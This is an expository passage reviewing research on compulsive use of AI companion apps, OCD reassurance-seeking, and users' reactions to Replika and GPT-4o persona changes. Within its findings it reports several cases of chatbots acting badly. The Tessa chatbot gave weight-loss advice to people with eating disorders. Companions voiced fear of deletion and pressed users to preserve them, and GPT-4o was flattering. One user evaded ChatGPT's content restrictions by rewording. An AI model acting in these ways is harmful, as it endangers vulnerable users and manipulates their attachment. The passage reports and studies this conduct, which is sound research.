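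The chatbot followed a script but still gave some unsafe responses. Fitzsimmons-Craft described how it asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised whatever they wrote. Clinicians who read the conversations found that some users had named physical signs of being underweight. The team changed the design and kept revising it as they read more conversations. Winecoff and Klyman cite the scripted chatbot's randomised prevention trial as a case of a rule-based chatbot using methods from cognitive behavioural therapy effectively.

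In March 2023, NEDA announced that its chatbot, Tessa, would replace its telephone helpline, which handled about 70,000 calls a year, according to Psychiatric Times. Users soon reported that Tessa was giving weight-loss advice, including about dieting and checking their weight. NEDA shut it down after an outcry on social media. Tessa had been running for more than a year by then, and early feedback had been good. NEDA said the company supplying the technology had replaced the scripted system, without telling NEDA, with a generative model that could write replies no specialist had seen.

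If NEDA's account is right, the trial of Tessa was sound but no longer applied to the product people were using. The trial had tested the script, and the product kept its name after the script was dropped. The published accounts do not attribute the harmful advice to memory, so Tessa is not evidence that stored goals do harm.

Tessa's case is a warning about how to test assistants that store a person's goals, because these assistants change in more ways than Tessa did. Companies replace the underlying model and redesign the memory, and each user's profile changes what the model receives even when the company updates nothing. A developer that tests an assistant with an empty memory has tested it only as the student first used it in January. To find out how it will answer her in April, the developer would have to test it with three months of notes in its memory, and repeat the test after every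 change to what the memory keeps.

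## Compulsive use of companion apps

Tasks such as writing an email or planning a week of packed lunches are finished at some point, even if the user struggles to stop, but a conversation with a companion character has no set end because the user came for the conversation itself. This makes heavy use hard to interpret. Someone who talks to a character for three hours may want to stop and feel unable to, or may be having a nice evening. Researchers have mostly tried to tell these apart with a checklist from the study of other behavioural addictions, such as gaming.

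### Six components of behavioural addiction

The psychologist Mark Griffiths drew up the checklist. He proposed that addictions, whether to a drug or to an activity, share six components. Suppose a sixteen-year-old role-plays every evening with a character on Character.AI. If she were addicted in Griffiths's sense, she might show them like this:

- *Salience*: the activity dominates her thoughts, and she plans tonight's scene during maths.
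- *Mood modification*: she uses it to change how she feels, for excitement or for comfort.
- *Tolerance*: she needs more of it for the same effect. Half an hour used to be enough, and now it takes three hours.
- *Withdrawal*: she feels low or anxious when she can't use the app.
- *Conflict*: the app gets in the way of sleep, school or friends, or she is angry with herself for using it.
- *Relapse*: she deletes the app, then reinstalls it a few days later.

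Some of these components are not worrying by themselves. A person who has just fallen in love, or is absorbed in a series of novels, also shows salience and mood modification. Conflict and relapse are more serious because they involve harm and failed attempts to stop. The components also describe a pattern without explaining it. Mood modification covers both the thrill of a new story and relief from loneliness, but only the relief works by negative reinforcement, as compulsively checking a door does.

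### Teenagers on Character.AI

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) applied the checklist to 318 posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum. The researchers searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "quit". They then used GPT-4o mini to pick out posts by writers aged 13 to 17, and removed irrelevant ones by hand. At the time, Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 in most countries. It began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

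Conflict was the most common component. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated that they could not stop, and in 40 they put the app ahead of everything else. One teenager spent every break and lunch on it and skipped classes. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, nearly 13 hours a day. Fifteen posts described quitting and coming back, often when the writer felt low.

In 43 of the posts, teenagers said they felt attached to their characters, and in 22 they treated a character as a companion or a real person. They more often said they had started using the apps to cope with stress (39 posts) or because they were lonely (24) than to be creative (10) or because they were bored (8). Some teenagers had built a character to replace a missing parent.

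A few posts suggest attachment to one character and the history shared with it. In six, teenagers described trying similar apps after an unwelcome change to Character.AI. One of them disliked the alternatives and was sorry to have left behind the character they cared about most. This suggests that novelty was not the main attraction, since the other apps were full of new characters. Others grieved when a character disappeared, including one who had "a whole life story going" with it.

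However, the search terms probably exaggerate how common attachment is. A search for "attach" will find people who say they are attached but miss a teenager who spends the whole night inventing space battles and would never use that word.

### Role-play, companionship and endless questions

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, searched more widely and found more fantasy than attachment. They looked for posts about AI chatbot addiction in 14 Reddit forums and kept 334 posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use. Three researchers sorted these by their main theme:

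| Type | Entries | What the user does | Circumstances and features linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist Roleplay | 125 | Becomes absorbed in fictional worlds and characters | Excessive daydreaming, customisation, several chats at once |
| Pseudosocial Companion | 86 | Becomes attached to a chatbot as if to a real person | Loneliness, agreeable replies, human-like appeals to emotion |
| Epistemic Rabbit Hole | 13 | Asks open-ended questions compulsively | Instant answers |

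They left the other 110 entries without a type. Some of the sorted entries could have fit either of two types, since a person can fall in love with a character in a story. In those cases the three researchers agreed on a primary type.

The "genie" in the title is the idea that a chatbot gives users exactly what they want, in any quantity, for almost no effort. This explains the role-play cases well. One writer could not stop thinking about how to continue "countless" stories. Others posted screenshots of several simultaneous chats, often with different versions of the same character. Such use is nearly the opposite of persona continuity, because the user can discard a character's history and start again whenever the story gets dull. In 22 of the role-play entries, the writer had a problem with excessive daydreaming. A chatbot can make daydreams more vivid by answering as the imagined person.

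The companion cases fit persona continuity better. Thirty-three describe an intimate relationship with a character, as a friend, relative or lover. Still, Shen and colleagues do not link memory to any of the three types. They mention it only in their discussion, suggesting that a chatbot that remembers conversations may make users feel understood and so keep them coming back. Role-players may also need memory, since a long story stops making sense if the model forgets which characters have died.

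What helped people stop also differed between the types, although the numbers are tiny. In 18 of the 19 role-play entries that mentioned hobbies or other creative outlets, such as writing or drawing, the person found them helpful. Spending more time with real people helped in all four companion cases that mentioned it and in none of the three role-play cases. If a larger study confirmed this, it would suggest the two groups want different things from the same app. Resetting a character's memory each night might then matter much more to the companion group than to the role-play group.

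The compulsive questioners resemble Hailey most. One felt anxious about going back to Google because blog posts take so long to reach the point. There are only 13 of them, perhaps because people who compulsively ask AI about a door lock or a lump on their body don't think of it as an addiction to AI. Barkhuff looked in an OCD forum instead and found 31 posts about compulsions involving AI.

### Companion roles and signs of addiction

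*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the forum studies, used a language model for most of the reading. It extracted 8,207 exchanges between people and AI companions from 248,830 posts on seven forums, with more than half of the posts coming from the Replika forum. The model then classified the companion's role in each exchange and marked whether the post showed any of the six components. The companion was a friend in 36% of the exchanges, a romantic partner in 31% and a coach in 13%.

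Salience was most common with soulmates (32% of exchanges) and romantic partners (29%). But disruption to work, relationships or personal goals was most common with coaches (25%), followed by guardians (19%) and friends (17%). This is surprising because a coach seems the least intimate of these roles. Practical reliance may be able to disrupt a life without any romance. The subject matter may also explain the result, since people talk to coaches about their jobs and goals, which would give the model more mentions of these to label as disrupted.

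The model readily found signs of addiction. In one example from the paper, a user sent an AI boyfriend a photograph of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work. The model labelled this as two signs of addiction, salience and mood modification, though most people would call it a crush. On a small sample, the model's judgements of addiction signs matched human labels 80% of the time, but even perfect agreement would not show that a user with these signs was addicted.

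The "twin", a companion that seems to share a deep understanding with its user, is the role closest to remembered history. One user said that a companion called Etta "knows so much about me". Only about 2% of exchanges involved a twin. Agarwal and colleagues did not check whether these companions had stored facts about their users or merely sounded familiar, which a fluent model can do without any memory.

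The three studies also put different things under the same six headings:

| Component | Most common related theme in Namvarpour and colleagues | Share of the 197 entries with symptoms in Shen and colleagues | Label in Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Feeling attached to bots (43 posts) | 55% | Temperament modification |
| Conflict | Frustration with their own use (60) | 32% | Life disruption |
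| Relapse | Quitting and returning (15) | 23% | Inability to quit |
| Withdrawal | Upset at changes to the app (22) | 19% | Anxiety after quitting |
| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better (13) | 14% | Mood modification |
| Tolerance | Use that began innocently (13) | Not listed | Attachment to chatbot |

One study counts attachment as salience, and another uses it in place of tolerance, the need for more and more time. But people can be attached without developing tolerance. A man might be devoted to the same character for years and still talk to her for only twenty minutes every evening. So when Agarwal and colleagues find "attachment" in 15% of exchanges with romantic partners, we can't conclude that 15% of those users needed increasing time with them.

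Mood modification looks rare among the teenagers only because the researchers coded 39 posts about coping with stress separately, as reasons for starting to use the app.

### What forum posts leave open

We can't estimate how common compulsive use is from these studies. Character.AI's Reddit forum has more than 2.5 million members, and most people who enjoy the app have no reason to write a post containing the phrase "I can't live without". Agarwal and colleagues did not search for words about addiction, but they took only popular posts from that forum, and a dramatic confession probably attracts more votes than a report of a pleasant chat.

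The posts can't establish a diagnosis either. Some teenagers mentioned conditions such as ADHD, but nobody interviewed them to confirm this or to find out whether they had OCD or an eating disorder. People also use "addicted" casually, about things like crisps and television.

Cause is even harder to establish, because the posts often describe changes in a teenager's life that came before changes in their use. One teenager used Character.AI only occasionally until "I started to sink into depression", and then used it every day. In 18 posts, teenagers used it less once they had new friends, a relationship or other priorities. These accounts suggest that distress and isolation drive use, at least for some. But a teenager whose mood slowly worsened because of the app might not have noticed the connection, and so might not have posted about it.

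The three studies of Reddit also overlap, so they are not independent samples. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a teenager on the Character.AI forum who was anxious when away from a bot but felt bad when chatting "because they're fake". Agarwal and colleagues quote an almost identical sentence but attribute it to a forum for people with AI boyfriends. One person may have posted twice, or one of the papers may name the wrong forum.

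### A four-week trial

In a much stronger test, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, while others received a daily personal topic, such as what they were grateful for, or a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

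By the end of the study, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether either change was caused by the chatbot or by something else, such as the time of year.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not randomise time, and participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

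The comparisons between the randomised groups are better evidence, and they do not fit the idea that a warmer character makes people more dependent. With usage time held equal, people who had the engaging voice were less dependent at the end than those who used text. Those given personal topics were also less dependent than those who chose their own, though slightly lonelier. These advantages faded among people who talked for longer. Among heavier users, those given non-personal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own.

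Vulnerability also mattered. Among people who already showed more problematic use after the first week, non-personal topics led to more problematic use by the end, and personal topics led to less. This fits the second meaning of "risk multiplier", in which a feature raises risk by a larger factor for people who are already vulnerable. Unexpectedly, the feature here was practical conversation rather than companionship. The average score for problematic use was 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so few participants can have had much of a problem to begin with.

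The trial also provides little evidence about the heaviest users. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and those who used ChatGPT most averaged 28. The teenager with 89 hours of screen time used a phone for more than 25 times as long as that group used ChatGPT. ChatGPT is also not a companion app, and most participants had never used one. Those who had were more dependent at the end of the trial, and Fang and colleagues suggest that they may have carried over habits from those apps.

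Nor did the researchers vary memory, so the trial can't show whether remembered history makes people more dependent.

### Does distress come first?

To find out whether distress leads to dependence or dependence to distress, researchers need to measure both in the same people more than once. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, did this with 3,843 Chinese pupils, whose average age was 13. The pupils completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety and AI dependence in one school term and again in the next. In simplified form, the researchers fitted two equations:

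*D*₂ = *aD*₁ + *bM*₁

*M*₂ = *cM*₁ + *eD*₁

*D* is dependence on AI, *M* is depression, and the small numbers mark the first and second surveys. The terms with *a* and *c* allow for the fact that people tend to stay as they were. What matters is *b*, the link from earlier depression to later dependence, and *e*, the link in the other direction. (The full model also allowed for age, gender and family status.)

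Huang and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.104. If two pupils were equally dependent on AI in the first survey but one was a standard deviation more depressed, that pupil would on average be about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent in the second. They estimated *e* at 0.018, which they could not distinguish from zero. When they replaced depression with anxiety, *b* was 0.078 and *e* was 0.018. The links from distress to dependence are modest, but they count as medium-sized by the usual standards for this kind of model.

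The pupils' reasons for using AI explained a small part of the link between depression or anxiety and dependence. Depressed and anxious pupils became more likely to use AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and pupils with those motives became more dependent. Using it for fun or information did not predict dependence. These results fit negative reinforcement better than novelty, since the pupils at risk were looking for relief.

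The study is less informative about companion apps than it first appears. Its definition of AI included service robots and voice assistants such as Siri. Huang and colleagues date the surveys to spring and autumn 2022, but they report giving pupils a definition that mentions ChatGPT, which was not released until November that year. Two surveys a few months apart would also miss harms that take years to develop or that come and go within a week.

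Huang and colleagues tested whether dependence makes people more depressed or anxious in general, so their results are also only indirect evidence about compulsions. The man with the front door could check more and more often while his score on a general anxiety questionnaire stayed the same, particularly if each check calmed him down.

Later work has not reversed the finding. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026) used three surveys and found that students who depended more on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which in turn was associated with less anxiety. The researchers warn against concluding that dependence protects people. Their scale combined reliance on AI for reassurance with worries about competition and being replaced by AI, so high scores may partly reflect students working hard with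 AI.

Studies that measure people once usually find a link between dependence on AI and distress. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* (2026), medical students who were more dependent on AI were also more anxious and depressed, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.32. Distress that leads to dependence would produce the same correlation, so this does not contradict Huang and colleagues. Nagata and colleagues conclude from the wider research that symptoms more consistently come before heavy AI use than after it. They also note that this research is almost entirely about depression and anxiety, with little on OCD.

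### Is "addiction" the right word?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming “AIholic”* that frequent chatbot use is not an addiction unless there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which research had not provided. They point out that new technologies have often set off moral panics, and they think other addiction researchers are repeating this mistake with chatbots. At least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction" already existed when they wrote, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They warn that labelling ordinary use as illness could lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation.

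The study of pupils in China shows how a scale can do this. Huang and colleagues counted a pupil as dependent if the average answer to five statements was above 2, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). A pupil who leaned towards disagreement on four statements (2) and towards agreement on the fifth (3) would average 2.2 and count as dependent. By this standard, 17% of pupils were dependent in the first survey and 24% in the second. The rise may be real, but neither figure measures how many pupils were addicted.

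Similar doubts apply to older technologies. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions whether a single total score can separate people with a problem from people who just use social media a lot. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of the field, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

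Shen and colleagues reply that some users describe the kind of harm critics want evidence of. One user no longer enjoyed old hobbies, kept reinstalling the app after deleting it, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. This user reported impaired control, distress and lost interests, and it seems unkind to call that ordinary use. Shen and colleagues add that failing to diagnose a real problem also does harm. They point to gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization's classification of diseases now recognises even though experts still argue about it. That diagnosis requires impaired control, gaming that takes priority over other interests, and continued gaming despite harm, usually over 12 months.

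This reply shows that such people exist, since a few credible accounts are enough to establish that. It does not answer the criticism of the scales, or show that chatbot addiction is a separate disorder rather than a new outlet for depression, loneliness or excessive daydreaming. The criteria for gaming disorder exclude trivial behaviour, so they would be a better starting point than the six components. They also do not count hours of use, which were a poor guide in Hailey's case too.

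Whether compulsive use of companion apps counts as an addiction matters less for someone who already has a compulsive condition. A person with OCD who confesses to a companion character for an hour every night may not be addicted to AI. The confession is a compulsion, and a therapist could treat it as one without waiting for experts to agree on a new diagnosis.

### Company for lonely people

Most accounts of companion apps are not about addiction. Agarwal and colleagues found some form of support in 73% of the exchanges they studied, and emotional support was the benefit users reported across the most roles. One user with an eating disorder said that a companion called Eleanor had encouraged them to eat and keep taking their medication. A writer in Shen and colleagues' study said a "comfort bot" had helped them work through trauma and seek medical care, even though the researchers were looking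 for stories of addiction.

Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, even over a short period. Their own trial is consistent with a small benefit but cannot confirm one. Surveys can make companions look harmful when they are not. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study in which Danish high school students who chatted with bots as friends were lonelier than students who did not use them. Lonely students have more reason to look for company, so this difference does not show that the bots made them lonelier.

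Relief from loneliness can also be short-lived. One person in Shen and colleagues' study kept using a chatbot because it felt good, but eventually it left them "feeling lonely again". The man with the door also gets only brief relief, which lasts until he reaches the pavement, but his fear is unfounded and he recovers by learning not to respond to it. Loneliness usually reflects a real lack of company, so there is no similar reason to make a lonely person endure it. A companion that helps someone through a bad evening may do them only good, unless it starts to replace evenings they could have spent with other people.

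## When a familiar persona changes or disappears

A companion character lasts only as long as a company keeps running the same model under the same rules, and companies change both. Users' reactions to these changes suggest how much a familiar persona matters to them. Researchers could hardly remove people's companions as an experiment, but Replika and OpenAI have each made similar changes for their own reasons.

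### Replika in February 2023

Until February 2023, Replika's paying subscribers could engage in sexual role-play with their AI companions. On February 3, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country, without warning. Companions that had always taken part now replied "let's change the subject". Some users who had never paid for the feature also said that their companion's personality had changed. On March 24, the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

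*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts from Replika forums before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. An automatic classifier rated about a quarter of the earlier posts as negative, and about 38% of the later ones. The researchers found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. The share of posts containing phrases that suggest poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Refunds were mentioned in 63 of the earlier posts and 321 of the later ones. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the classifier had labelled sad. They judged that 65 were explicitly sad, and that 40 linked the sadness to having lost the companion altogether.

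These posts end in February, so they can't show whether people felt better once they could go back to the old version. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. If the update made their companion cold, users expected their mourning to be 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could return to the old version. But when the update changed nothing, the option to return raised expected mourning from 8 to 16. The researchers suggest that having the option made people wonder whether something had changed. Imagined mourning is weak evidence of how people would actually feel, but this kind of doubt could matter a good deal to someone prone to checking.

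### GPT-4o from August 2025 to February 2026

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most people's access to it. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option for paying users. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13.

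This case helps to separate a persona from its memory, because users could keep their stored memories and still feel that the character had gone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who expected a "family" of characters to keep all their memories under GPT-5 but not to be "the same beings". Another user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

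The remark about Rui comes from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of 1,482 English posts tagged #keep4o from the nine days around the switch. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Almost half of the posts about dependence also expressed attachment. Most of the remaining posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories.

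For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from the same hashtag, up to the end of March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort them. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history. These users seem to have cared more about the model's manner than about what it had stored about them, although Wu recorded at most two reasons per post.

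We can't tell from either study how ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users felt. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who don't mind a change rarely join a campaign against it. Some people with AI companions even preferred GPT-5. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed such people for *Large Language Lovers*, and one said the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

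### Grief, withdrawal or a lost tool

The distress could be grief for a relationship, withdrawal (one of the six components of addiction described earlier) from a habit, or frustration at losing a useful tool. An angry post could come from any of the three, but each kind of distress should respond differently to a replacement and change differently over time. The predictions below follow from what each explanation means, and no study has tested the explanations against one another.

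| | Grief | Withdrawal | Lost tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should bring relief | The same character, even for a few minutes a day | Any chatbot that is equally rewarding | Any product that does the job as well |
| Who should be most upset | People who felt closest to the character | People who used it most and had struggled to cut down | People with the most work built around it |
| How the distress should change | It eases slowly and returns with reminders | It peaks early and fades if the person stays away | It ends when a replacement works |

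Much of what users reported resembles grief. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika, but to mourn the Replika more than anything else except a pet. If they saw Replika purely as a tool, they should have expected to mourn it about as much as the app. However, the researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums, with help from the company's chief executive, so the sample probably included many of the company's most devoted users.

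Users' distress fits withdrawal from specific features better than withdrawal from chatting in general, because Replika and ChatGPT were both still available at any hour. Replika's users had lost sexual role-play, and GPT-4o's users had lost a model known for flattery. To separate this kind of withdrawal from grief, researchers could offer people a different character that is just as warm and flattering. If they soon settled down with it, habit would explain more of their distress than the relationship would.

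For some people, GPT-4o was a tool. One post Lai quotes describes it as a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal as a "huge blow". An English-language comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) complained that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, argues that research on attachment supports reading the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. Lai's figures suggest that this is too simple, since a substantial minority complained about lost work and many people had both complaints.

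People were also angry that nobody had asked them. Lai found that posts with words such as "forced" were more than three times as likely as most others to mention users' rights, but no more likely to use the language of grief. There were only 31 such posts, but they are a reason not to treat the size of a protest as a measure of distress.

Lee and colleagues' study comes closest to showing how feelings changed over time. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a forum for people with AI partners. The mood had been improving slightly before GPT-5 arrived, then began a slow decline, with little sudden change at the switch. This looks like neither withdrawal, which should peak early, nor fading grief. ChatGPT kept changing during those months, and different people may have been posting by the end. Only a study that followed the same people could show whose distress passed.

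None of this shows that familiar personas make compulsions worse, because a person can grieve for a companion without ever having used it compulsively. The things people do to avoid losing a character are more directly linked to compulsion.

### Saving, rebuilding and testing a character

Many of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed kept "memory documents" about the relationship, in the product itself or in programs such as Google Docs. They recorded milestones, removed outdated notes to stay within memory limits, and repeated "anchor" phrases that seemed to bring back the character's usual manner. Some copied their notes and instructions into Claude, Gemini or Grok to rebuild the character there. One replaced the word "love" with "glow" to avoid triggering ChatGPT's restrictions.

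People in China responded similarly in July 2026, when several companies withdrew or restricted companion characters as new national rules took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts on the social platform RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users exported their chats, moved characters to other services, and tested whether the copies remembered their shared past. Some felt that the character had returned. Others had the full record but felt they were talking to a stranger, and one described it as losing a lover for a second time.

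Most of this resembles looking after a photo album. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) calls some of the protocols that users develop to carry a companion through updates "ritualistic practices", but a ritual in that everyday sense, such as a couple's harmless habit of always saying goodnight in the same way, is not a compulsion. A more useful test is the stopping rule that Zaboski and colleagues apply to reassurance, which here means asking whether the person stops once the file is saved or only when it feels safe to stop.

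Suppose a woman has talked every evening for a year to a character called Tom. On Sundays she spends ten minutes saving a summary of the week. After an update, she asks Tom about the cottage they made up together, and he describes it correctly. She is relieved, but then she wonders whether he remembered it or just read it from her notes, so she asks again in different words. By midnight she has asked eleven times. The Sunday summary is ordinary care, but the repeated questions have become much like the man's visits to his front door.

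Her check is also less reliable than his. A door handle behaves the same way each time, but a model's replies usually vary even when nothing has changed, so one of them will eventually sound wrong. If the product uses old chats as memory, her tests become part of it, and Tom may start to bring up the cottage unprompted. The stove experiments suggest that repeated checking would also make her less sure of what she had already checked. Researchers haven't tested any of this with companion characters.

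Her fear is more realistic than the man's, however, because companies do change characters without notice, while his door is nearly always locked. A therapist could not honestly tell her that Tom is safe, and checking once after a known update is sensible. It would be more worrying if she checked when nothing had happened, gave up sleep to do it, or could not stop questioning a doubtful answer.

A few users describe something close to this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 posts on endings from AI companion forums. Users who believed they could still recover a companion often kept trying to repair it, while those who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on it and move on. One person repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new chat, knowing that the character would soon "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence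 of pain." We don't know whether this person had a diagnosis. Hope that a companion will return might help keep such a cycle going. In Yuan and colleagues' study, one user advised others not to discard the original character because access might come back, which was practical advice but could also keep someone checking for months.

Zaboski and colleagues mention a related risk for people with hoarding disorder, who become distressed when they discard things. A chatbot can keep suggesting more things to check before they throw anything away. Saved transcripts could also be distressing to delete, and relatives would not see them pile up because they take up no room at home.

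### A fear of hurting the bot

One person in Barkhuff's study of an OCD forum used to love chatting with a character bot and thought of it as a friend. Then they began to worry that they had hurt its feelings, just as they worried about hurting real people. Barkhuff classes this as harm OCD, in which people have unwanted fears that they have hurt someone or will do so. The person's existing fear seems to have spread to the bot once they thought of it as a friend.

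Barkhuff's summary of the post does not mention a compulsion, but it is easy to imagine one. The person might apologise, ask whether the character is upset, and feel better when it says no. The character would then be both the supposed victim and the source of reassurance. Memory could make this worse, because a character that remembers yesterday's insult can bring it up. But a lasting record of friendly chats might calm someone whose worry is mild.

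Another forum user feared that a real person was behind the bot, and that raising a taboo subject had "tortured" that person. Anyone who knows how chatbots work could explain that this is very unlikely, but the explanation might become another reassurance that the user keeps asking for.

Some characters produce messages that seem likely to provoke this kind of fear, even if nobody intended it. Lee and colleagues' interviewees described companions that said they were afraid of disappearing, expressed panic about a change of model, or asked for memory documents. These messages moved many of the interviewees and probably encouraged some to rebuild the character elsewhere. Someone with harm OCD might feel responsible for keeping the character alive, and saving its memory every night would then relieve guilt as well as fear of loss.

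### Continuity, retirement and gradual endings

Companies that keep a character the same may deepen people's attachment to it, and they hurt those people if they then change it abruptly. Harrison Dupré, in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, reports that people who had gone through mental health crises involving ChatGPT remembered its April 2025 memory upgrade as the point when it began to feel like a close friend. Some later felt manipulated by this intimacy. They were looking back after a crisis, and OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o the same month, so they may have blamed memory too much. But several lawsuits also list memory among the features alleged to have harmed users, and Harrison Dupré describes GPT-4o's retirement as a response to such suits. Keeping GPT-4o for the people who loved it would have meant still offering a model that OpenAI itself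 considered worse than GPT-5 on emotional reliance.

Abruptly removing a persona is not a treatment for compulsive use. Patients choose exposure and response prevention, and they go through it with help, usually in steps. When a company removes a character, nobody has prepared the users, and they can open another chatbot within a minute. Lee and colleagues found that changes and restrictions rarely ended these relationships and that people mostly looked for workarounds.

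Companies have handled such changes in different ways:

| Change | Notice | What users could keep or recover |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | The earlier version, seven weeks later, for those who had joined before February |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, August 2025 | Little or none | GPT-4o, within days, for paying users |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | About two weeks | Other models in ChatGPT |
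| Doubao withdraws companion characters in China, July 2026 | Varied between Chinese services | No option to export conversations, according to a user |
| Qianwen ends chats with existing characters in China, July 2026 | Varied between Chinese services | An export of conversations, according to a user |

Wu reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI gave more warning before the second withdrawal than before the first, but Wu found that posting still peaked around the second, in February. The campaign had grown by then and the loss looked permanent, which could explain the peak even if the warning helped. People may also have learned from GPT-4o's return in August that protest works.

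Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that no major companion platform had deliberately designed an ending. They propose a cloud-shaped companion that users would know from the start was temporary. When a user made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the companion would suggest ending the relationship and review what the user had learned. They offer this design as an illustration and have not tested it on users. It might suit someone who used a companion to practise conversation, but a character that announces its own end could be a bad fit for the person who feared hurting a bot's feelings.

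The better evidence for planned endings comes from people who chose to stop. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, they seemed more able to move on than people whose companion a company had changed, though they may have been readier to leave in the first place. One of them, with help from a non-romantic AI assistant, set firm rules: no return to the chat, no "one last message", and no replacement character. These rules closely resemble response prevention, though the writer didn't use the term. The writer kept to them even when "every part of me wanted to break them", and said that the most important thing had been not to face it alone.

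No study has yet compared a gradual ending with a sudden one. A company that plans to retire a character could do so by setting an end date for all users and shortening chats each week beforehand for a randomly chosen group. It would need to follow both groups for some months afterwards and measure how sad they felt and how often they tried to bring the character back.

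## Messages the assistant sends first

In nearly all the cases so far, the person started the exchange. The man on the pavement had to think of the door, take out his phone and type a question, and on a good morning he might reach the station without doing so. A check-in from the assistant reaches him whether or not he was thinking about the door.

### How a message can act on a compulsion

A message can work as a cue, a signal that brings on an urge because it has often come just before a reward or relief. A gambler whose phone has buzzed before many evenings of betting may want to bet when it buzzes again, even before reading the text. For the man with the door, the words probably matter more than the buzz. Even a kind question like "Did you get out of the house all right?" reminds him of the lock.

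An unread message can also feel unfinished. Some people with OCD have what clinicians call "not just right" experiences, a vague sense that something is incomplete, without fear of a particular disaster. They may need to clear the message whatever it is about, so a text from one of OpenAI's dots about a price cut could set off the urge as easily as a question about feelings.

An assistant can also reassure someone who hasn't asked. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Suppose the man links his to a smart lock, and it texts him "Front door locked" at 8.05 every morning. The text is true, and most people would find it handy. But he no longer practises tolerating doubt on the way to the station, as exposure and response prevention requires. Because he never asks, a researcher counting his requests for reassurance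 would think he had improved. Then one morning the lock's battery dies, no text comes, and he takes this as a sign that the door is open.

Researchers have not tested this last route with AI assistants, and it is based on the older clinical account of reassurance. Some evidence supports the other two.

### Notifications, streaks and progress bars

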